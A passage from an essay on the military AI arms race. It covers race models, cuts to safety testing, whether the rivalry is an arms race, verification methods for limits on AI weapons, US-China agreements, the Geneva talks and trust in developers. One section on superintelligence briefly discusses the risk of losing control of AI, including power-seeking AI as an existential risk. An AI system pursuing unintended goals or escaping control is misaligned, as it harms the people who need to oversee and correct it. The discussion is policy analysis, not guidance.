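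Secrecy between rival armed forces may still be unwise. Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also suggests that secrecy can be harmful. In this model, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ partly because teams in the 2013 model cannot watch each other and respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the 2013 model to companies, describes it as a static game.

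Other assumptions also limit how well the 2013 model applies to weapons. It assumes that only the winner's AI matters, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that less safety always means more speed. In a contest over drones, the slower side still gets its drones, and a faulty one may kill its owner's troops without hurting the rival. Skipping tests also doesn't always save time. The model fits better where one side's accident would harm both, as in nuclear warning. Its percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of any real risk.

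### Pressure to cut testing

Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices. This game cannot show how a defence ministry would behave, but the results suggest that races are particularly dangerous when both sides believe they are behind.

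Armed forces have good reason to resist this pressure because they want weapons that work, but they also accept many accidents as part of the job. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. The same airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. The pressure came from a budget rather than a rival, so the case shows that schedules can cut testing short, but not that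 military competition does.

Slow bureaucracy does not prevent such shortcuts. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from idea to first operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight.

American officials now cite rivals as a reason to change their rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries could do and the lessons of the war in Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. In October, Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away", as Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports. He was talking about barriers to new technology in general, not safety tests specifically, but the deep cuts to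 the Pentagon's testing office in 2025 make it reasonable to worry that testing requirements will be among the rules dropped.

### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre described these dangers in an article that argued there was no AI arms race. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms race growth at more than 10 per cent.

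Military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race by that test. By one estimate, the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He thought "security dilemma" was a better description.

Scharre had not changed his mind by October 2025, when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", which the side that uses the technology better will win. The eight bottlenecks that Steckler identifies in the Pentagon's adoption of AI fit that description well. Scharre does accept that an "arms race in speed" could occur, in which each side automates more because the other has become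 faster, and neither gains anything.

The American response to China's September 2025 parade looks more like an ordinary arms race. In *US, China race to build AI weapons* (April 2026), Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian presented the early start at Anduril's Ohio factory as a response to the parade in an escalating global contest. But their evidence comes largely from unnamed American defence and intelligence officials, and Anduril had announced the factory in January 2025, before the parade.

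American budget plans have changed much more since Scharre wrote. The Pentagon has asked for $53.6 billion for drones and related systems in fiscal 2027. According to Military Times, this includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion to defend against them, but only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The drone request is about 3.6 per cent of the nearly $1.5 trillion the administration wants to spend on defence. That is several times Scharre's figures for AI, although much of the money would go on things other than AI. Total defence spending would be about 50 per cent larger than the year before, an increase far above Wallace's threshold.

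Congress has not agreed to this. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that $350 billion of the total depends on a special budget bill, including about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. It is unclear whether this $50 billion is the same money as the $53.6 billion. The House has backed only $60 billion in extra defence spending, mostly for munitions and current wars, and the Senate has stalled.

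Even without the special bill, the annual defence budget would be the largest in American history when adjusted for inflation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. But at 3.22 per cent of national income, it would be well below the Cold War average.

Wallace's test also requires the other side's spending to grow fast. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, above the range he considers normal but below his threshold, and outsiders disagree about how much the official figure leaves out. In late 2026 the United States was trying to increase its spending at an arms-race rate but did not yet have the money, and the public evidence does not show China doing the same. Scharre's preferred term is still safer, although his argument from small budgets has become much weaker.

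The words governments use may affect the outcome. Scharre advises them not to talk of an "AI arms race", because a rival that believes in one has more reason to skimp on testing. In the stag hunt, such talk lowers each side's estimate of p, the probability that the other will cooperate.

### Three dangers in a race to superintelligence

The largest prize in such a race would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Some people think the first country to build it could dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races for it could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody can control.

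An arms race in military AI could lead to war. It would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, so each side might expect to win. Scharre told Rodriguez that fighting may be the only way to compare two armies' swarming software.

A government might also attack to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that one would, since many politicians would dismiss the threat as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think it might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

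The danger of losing control of AI has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Engineers cannot yet be sure that a very capable AI will pursue the goals they intended, and a race would leave them less time to solve this problem. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Researchers still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

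They also claim that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, thinks "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to gain from it. American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

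This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A secret programme would leave few public signs, as Rendall and colleagues partly concede when they limit their claim about Chinese behaviour to what is visible "in public". The American rule of November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese companies also looks more like racing than the H200 sales did. Finally, the claim concerns only superintelligence, and China could have little interest in that while still building autonomous drones as fast as it can.

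### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make its AI safe, whereas one only just ahead would risk losing its lead if it slowed down. The United States could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

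*Racing to the Precipice* gives him some support, because the leader's safety rises with its lead. But trying to get further ahead may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

Rendall and colleagues also object that China might attack before the United States had finished, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Their most important objection is that a lead makes AI safer only if the government that holds it is willing to slow down, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about that. In May 2026 Michael put the American lead at six to 12 months and hoped to extend it, according to The Cipher Brief. Nobody knows whether a year would be long enough to make a superintelligent AI safe, even if Washington spent all of it on the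 problem.

Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of great-power rivalry, takes the contest as given and thinks that the United States "can compete—and win". Rendall and colleagues reply that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Supporters of a lead still have a good answer. As Jervis argued in general terms in 1978, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, so a peaceful rival may not stay peaceful. A lead would insure against a rival turning hostile, but trying to gain one may provoke that hostility.

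Rendall and colleagues would prefer the United States to develop and share ways to keep AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The idea is harder to apply to ordinary military AI, because advice that makes a rival's drones more reliable may also make them better at killing.

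### How the rival's reaction changes the sum

In the baseline example, the expected loss is 8.6 from building and 10 from restraint. If building provokes the rival so strongly that q_b is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the expected loss from building rises to 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, which is worse than restraint. A weaker reaction is enough to make building worse if the race also leads the state to test less. If q_b is 0.8 and *a* rises from 3 to 4, the expected loss from building is 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.4.

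The analysis so far assumes that the rival has only a 50 per cent chance of fielding the system if the state does not build it. An ambitious rival might have a 90 per cent chance whatever the state did. The expected harm from restraint would then be 0.9 × 20 = 18, while the expected harm from building would still be 10.2, so building would be much the better choice.

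## Verifying limits on military AI

A government may be able to check what its rival builds even if it cannot tell whether the rival is driven by fear or ambition. Verification is checking, by agreed or national means, whether a party keeps to a limit it has accepted. Agreed means include inspections and data exchanges, and national means include satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Good verification would make restraint less risky, since a state in the stag hunt should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above two in three.

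### What inspectors have to establish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a clearly defined task when it inspects a country's civilian nuclear sites. It tries to detect the diversion of enough material for a bomb early enough for other governments to respond. For separated plutonium, that means detecting the diversion of 8 kilograms within about a month. It must also judge whether the country has declared all its sites, which is much harder. IAEA inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light in 1991, according to Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

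Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, because nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's behaviour that other experts would generally accept.

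Software is also easy to copy and hide. Missiles require factories and launchers, which are harder to conceal, but a state that deletes one copy of a targeting model in front of inspectors may have kept others. Even if inspectors find a model, they may learn little about its purpose. Software that counts vehicles in aerial photographs for a transport ministry can do the same for an artillery unit.

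Software updates are probably the worst problem for verification. A drone might carry a camera, a model that recognises vehicles, and an instruction to hold fire until an operator presses a button. Deleting that instruction would make the drone an autonomous weapon without changing how it looks. A state could send the update to its whole fleet overnight, so the month that the IAEA allows itself to detect diverted plutonium would be far too long.

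### The transparency-security trade-off

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to arm less, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring. An inspection has to reveal enough about a state's arms to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state.

The inspecting side wants to see as much as possible because it will not disarm unless it can expect to catch cheating in time. But the same information can reveal other capabilities or possible targets, as the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* points out. The inspecting side therefore has a minimum level of openness it will accept, and the inspected side has a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no inspection will satisfy both, even if both governments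 want fewer weapons.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. American intelligence also used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi armed forces, as American newspapers reported in 1999. Saddam Hussein's government had good reason to fear that the inspections would help the United States bomb it.

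States have sometimes verified arms limits without revealing how their weapons are designed. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. This worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors did not need to know how they were built. A limit on what software may do is harder to verify this way, because a state that hides the software also hides most of the evidence of whether it is complying.

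*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. Inspectors need more access if they cannot easily distinguish the military technology from a civilian one, and the same access exposes more secrets if the technology is part of many other systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, whose military and civilian forms are nearly indistinguishable and likely to be in wide use across society. Verifying limits on military AI would therefore require extensive access, which would expose many secrets.

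*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states could control the development of superintelligence even without an ideal balance between openness and secrecy. This is plausible if each government thinks that winning the race would endanger it too, because it would then need only modest reassurance to hold back. The argument is weaker for drones, because few governments think that winning a drone race would endanger them.

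### A rule that a human must approve each strike

If two states agreed that a human must approve each drone strike, an inspector would need a complete list of strikes, evidence that a person had approved each one beforehand, and some assurance that the software could not attack without approval.

All of this evidence is sensitive. The list shows which units are active and where. An approval record contains what the operator saw, so it reveals how good the cameras are and how close the drones get before anyone notices them. The software is even more sensitive, because an enemy who has it can work out which decoys will fool it.

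Inspectors could limit the exposure by examining only a random sample of strikes. If a state carried out 400 strikes in a month, 20 of them without human approval, inspectors who opened 30 records would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only four strikes lacked approval, the chance would fall to 27 per cent. To raise it back to 80 per cent, the state would have to expose about 130 records, nearly a third of the total.

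The calculation assumes that the records are honest and that "approval" has a clear meaning. Many drones in Ukraine keep going after jamming cuts the radio link. A human approved the strike if the operator had already chosen the target, but not if the drone chose it after losing contact. The same recognition software can follow a chosen target or select a new one, and the wreckage may look the same in either case. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

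Verification is also difficult because most strikes would happen in wartime, when a state is least willing to admit inspectors, who might come from the country it is attacking. In peacetime, inspectors could examine software and watch exercises, but the state could change the software on the first day of a war.

### What each method can find

Governments could combine several methods, since each works better for some limits than for others.

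| Method | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | Limits it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Large concentrations of computing power | Hidden or scattered sites, smuggled chips | Caps on total computing power |
| Monitoring training runs | A larger model than the state declared | Undeclared chips, small specialised models | Caps on the most powerful new models |
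| Inspecting weapons | Numbers, sensors, onboard computers and current software | Hidden stocks, later updates | Caps on numbers, bans on certain hardware |
| Tamper-evident logs | Missing approvals and records that someone changed later | Unlogged weapons, automatic or careless approvals | Human-approval rules |
| National intelligence | Large sites, tests and use in battle | Secrecy, decoys, civilian cover | Bans on large programmes or visible conduct |

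Counting chips is the closest AI equivalent of tracking plutonium. According to Allison and Herzog, nuclear monitors concentrate on the production of bomb material because the final work on a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. Training the largest AI models also requires large sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

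Running a finished model takes far fewer chips and much less power than training one. Thirty-eight H100 chips can hold a model of three trillion parameters, and they would use about 50 kilowatts and fit in one room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states could hide or disperse data centres, and that there is "a large leap" from finding one to knowing what it does. Customs records can help count chips, as they do for export controls, but they will miss chips that a country makes for itself.

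Inspectors could learn more by monitoring the training itself. In a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different code. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model on those chips would have trouble producing a record that matched the fingerprints.

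This could enforce a cap on very large models, including those with the strongest hacking abilities. It would do almost nothing to limit drones, whose recognition models a small team can train on a few chips in days. It also wouldn't catch a state that adapted a published model for military use, as Chinese researchers did with Llama.

Many of the best technical methods for verification are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them, and are hopeful that enough political will could produce strong verification. But greater access brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors who walk through a data centre may see more than those who receive only fingerprints. Technical methods matter mostly because they could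 show compliance while revealing less.

Weapons inspections are better suited to hardware than to behaviour. Inspectors can count drones and see whether a model has an onboard computer. A state that promised to build only drones without one could therefore prove much of its compliance, but it would lose the AI guidance that makes drones useful under jamming. Inspectors could also compare the fingerprint of a drone's software with that of an approved version. Ruling out later changes would require a chip that blocked any update a rival state had not approved, and hardly any army would give an enemy that control over repairs to its weapons.

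Logs of human approval could ease the conflict between openness and secrecy by delaying disclosure. Each day, a state would send its rival only cryptographic fingerprints of that day's approval records. A year later, when the locations and footage were less sensitive, it would hand over the records that inspectors chose. The inspectors could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed those records in the meantime. In a war between the two states, the side under attack would also have its own list of strikes and could demand the record for any of them.

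A log would also show some careless approvals, such as one operator accepting 50 targets in two minutes, but not whether an operator who spent a minute on each target was really thinking. It would not cover drones that the state never connected to the system, or expose an approval that software generated at the time of the strike. A year's delay is also long for a state that wants to respond to cheating before it loses a war.

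National intelligence does not require the other side's consent. Allison and Herzog credit it and the IAEA with keeping the odds of undetected nuclear proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. However, it often produces suspicion rather than proof, and a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programmes, which could help with software because engineers know what they have written. These programmes are likely to work much better in countries where engineers can report violations without being imprisoned.

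None of these methods is suited to verifying a promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Inspectors could check it only by studying nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the clearest historical test of a ban without inspection. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty created no inspectorate. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

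The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in the early 1970s that outwardly made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could settle the question without access to the city. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.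 In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later a study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

A programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years because it resembled civilian industry. This is a bad precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons that has no inspections, because military AI resembles civilian industry at least as closely and can involve far fewer people.

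The effect on the United States is less clear. President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones had much military use. Soviet cheating created a danger, but the United States had not given up a weapon it thought it needed. A government that believed autonomous drones could decide a war would give up much more by renouncing them.

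Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. That objection fits Coe and Vaynman's theory almost exactly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point, and calls the statement the first step of its kind between the two countries. It was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

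The statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to interpret warning data or to advise the leader who decides. Both may well still keep to it, because few leaders would want to hand this decision to a machine. The main reason to do so would be to make retaliation look more certain, and a country with secure second-strike forces has little need for that.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The channel could help one side explain after an accident that its drone fired by mistake, but it would not give the other side a way to check the explanation. Trump also did not want more openness about American AI, saying,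 "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The November understanding is broader than the nuclear statement and much vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of it in one interview on 20 November. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second, as The Straits Times quotes him, covers only a "major military operation", which neither country should start without a person taking part in the decision. The second would be very easy to satisfy because people order nearly every large operation anyway. A state could keep this promise while its drones chose their own targets.

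China's published account is even more general. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua. This does not contradict Bessent, but it calls for cooperation and does not record a rule, and it does not mention weapons or military operations. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain safety measures together, according to *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек* in the Russian newspaper AiF.

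TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, even a perfect inspection could not show that either side had broken the agreement.

### The Geneva weapons conference

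The wider negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

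Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

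In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed a narrow ban, covering only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that learn by themselves beyond human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would probably fall outside that description.

The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the members chose a weaker one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed a resolution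 in October calling for negotiations.

The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Those categories make moral sense, but compliance would be hard to verify, since a drone may need only a different recognition model to attack soldiers instead of tanks. A binding protocol might not provide for inspections either, as none of the existing protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has an inspection system.

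### Whether unverified rules are worth having

Many arms control agreements have had little verification. In her 2026 book, the subject of New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman asks why rivals accept intrusive inspections in some agreements and rely on minimal transparency in others. She argues in part that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. Rules without inspectors could therefore be the only kind available for military AI for some time.

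Supporters of such rules argue that most governments do not decide afresh each day whether to cheat, because a rule changes what officers learn, what engineers build and what lawyers approve. They add that it gives allies and journalists a standard to cite when a state breaks it. The United States made a similar argument for a non-binding text at the 2021 review conference. According to Stern's German-language *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, its delegation said the text would help clarify what international law requires and "promote standards for responsible conduct".

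The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is encouraging because no army is known to have used them on any scale since, even though the protocol has no inspectors. But states agreed to the ban before armies had fielded these lasers widely, and armies probably lost little by giving them up, since they have many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomous drones that work through jamming are far more valuable to them.

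The record on anti-personnel mines is mixed. Supporters of a ban left the consensus-based talks and signed their own treaty in 1997, a route that some campaigners now recommend for autonomous weapons. More than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. The treaty changed the behaviour of Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states for years, but in 2025 they decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, which was not bound by it.

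Sceptics of arms control think even good verification achieves little, because a government that catches another cheating must still be willing to act. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that hostile governments do not give up capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that the United States is reluctant to denounce violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

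Sceptics have a strong argument that an unverified rule may restrain the United States more than its rivals, even if all of them signed with the same intentions, because American society is more open. An American programme that broke a treaty would have to get past congressional committees, journalists and employees who might object. A Chinese or Russian programme would face fewer such obstacles. But the United States also keeps a great deal secret, and a Chinese official who remembers that UN inspections were used for spying could make a similar complaint about American good faith.

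The value of an unverified rule depends mainly on how much a state would lose if it kept the rule and its rival did not. A state that keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches loses little if a rival automates its own, so it has little reason not to promise this, but a state that gives up autonomous drones could lose a war to a rival that keeps them. For weapons like these drones, Fujimoto and Benz suggest confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits. For example, two armed forces could tell each other how they test autonomous weapons without promising to build fewer of them.

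Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open in principle to a deal, and that at present they are not. Trump's refusal to "open it up" and Russia's conduct in Geneva support that judgement. Technical work on verification may still be worth doing now, because it takes years and a political opening could be short.

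### How verification changes the sum

In the baseline example, the expected loss is 10 from restraint and 8.6 from building. Suppose both states accept a limit with credible verification, which cuts q_r, the chance that the rival fields its system anyway, from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected loss from restraint then falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4, making restraint clearly the better choice.

If the check does not work, the rival may sign the agreement and cheat. With q_r at 0.8, the expected loss from restraint is 0.8 × 20 = 16, nearly twice the expected loss from building. If the agreement persuaded the state to hold back, the state would have been better off without it.

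A government will rarely know which of these situations it is in. If it puts the chance that the check works at w, the expected cost of restraint is:

4w + 16 × (1 − w) = 16 − 12w

This equals 8.6 when w is about 0.62, so the government should accept the limit only if it is at least 62 per cent confident in the check. Nuclear inspectors with access to declared sites might well provide that much confidence. No existing method provides nearly that much confidence for a rule that a human must approve each drone strike.

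## How trust in the developer changes the assessed risk

Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, argued that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. He used this example against theorists who explain world politics mainly by how much military power each state has. North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, so the example was partly hypothetical, but few Americans would have disagreed with it.

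In the 1980s, the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. In his view, the threat a state poses depends on its power, its proximity, its ability to attack and the intentions others see in it. He thought this theory explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than power alone.

Both arguments apply to military AI, because any estimate of the harm from a rival's system includes a guess about whether the rival would use it. Two American planners who agree on the number and quality of China's drones can still disagree about h_r, the harm to a state that has no such system, if one thinks Beijing mainly wants to deter an attack and the other expects it to invade Taiwan.

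Walt wrote about perceived intentions, and perceptions can be wrong. Wendt's example is Montezuma, the Aztec ruler who supposedly took the Spanish for gods. Historians now doubt the story, but it illustrates how much harm misplaced trust can do.

### Aims, competence and openness to correction

Trust in a developer of military AI can mean several things. People may trust its aims, meaning they do not expect it to attack them. They may trust its competence, meaning they expect its weapons to do what its commanders intend and its crews to notice when they don't. Or they may trust it to look for its mistakes, admit them and fix them.

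A government can deserve trust in its aims, its competence or its openness without deserving all three. In 2003 Britain had little reason to doubt American aims, but an American Patriot battery killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado. A British military inquiry published its findings the following year, so other armed forces could learn from them. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for 13 years. Both accidents involved fatal incompetence, but Soviet secrecy also prevented anyone from correcting it.

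### One drone swarm and three owners

Suppose an army keeps a swarm of several hundred attack drones near a state's border, and the drones can select their own targets. A deliberate attack would do 50 units of harm to the state, and an accident in which the drones strayed across the border would do 10. The invented figures below compare three possible owners of the same swarm.

| Owner | Chance of a deliberate attack | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
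|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that tests carefully | 20% | 10% | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| An ally that tests carelessly | 0% | 30% | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| The state's own army | 0% | 20% | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The rival's swarm is the most dangerous, but only because of the risk of a deliberate attack. The ally's swarm is three times as likely as the rival's to cause an accident. If the ally tested its drones as carefully as the rival does, the expected harm from them would fall from 3 to 1. Closer relations with the ally would not reduce it, because treaties do not make drones less likely to misidentify what they detect. Allies also tend to operate close together, as the Tornado crew did with the Patriot battery, so a state may be more exposed to its allies' accidents than to its enemies'.

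Friendship does affect what happens after an accident. Britain did not suspect the United States of shooting down the Tornado on purpose, but Iran maintained that the USS Vincennes had deliberately shot down its airliner in 1988. If the state in the example would probably mistake the rival's stray drones for an attack and fire back, the harm from an accident might be 30 instead of 10. The expected harm from the rival's swarm would then rise from 11 to 13, with no change in the chance of an accident.

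The table also leaves out the possibility that a government uses the swarm against its own people, which would make the figure for the state's own army too low.

Evidence about a rival's competence can change the estimate in either direction. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published in 2024, collects Chinese defence experts' views on their country's obstacles to developing and fielding military AI. If these experts are right, a planned Chinese attack using AI is less likely to succeed than many Americans fear, so h_r is smaller. But an army that has trouble making its systems work may also have more accidents with them, which would increase the risk.

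CSET also warns that it is hard to establish how advanced either country's armed forces are in military AI, and harder to compare them directly. Experts may exaggerate their country's weaknesses to win funding, as American officials sometimes do.

### The objection that trust is a double standard

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in 1999 that Western experts treat "us" as responsible and "them" as unstable, according to Inkstick's *Oriental is for rugs not for foreign policy*. In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), he found the same attitude among conservatives and liberals. Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, said the real danger came from "some miserable Third World country". Hans Bethe, a physicist admired for his work on disarmament, thought "more responsible countries" had to keep nuclear weapons to deter such a country from using them.

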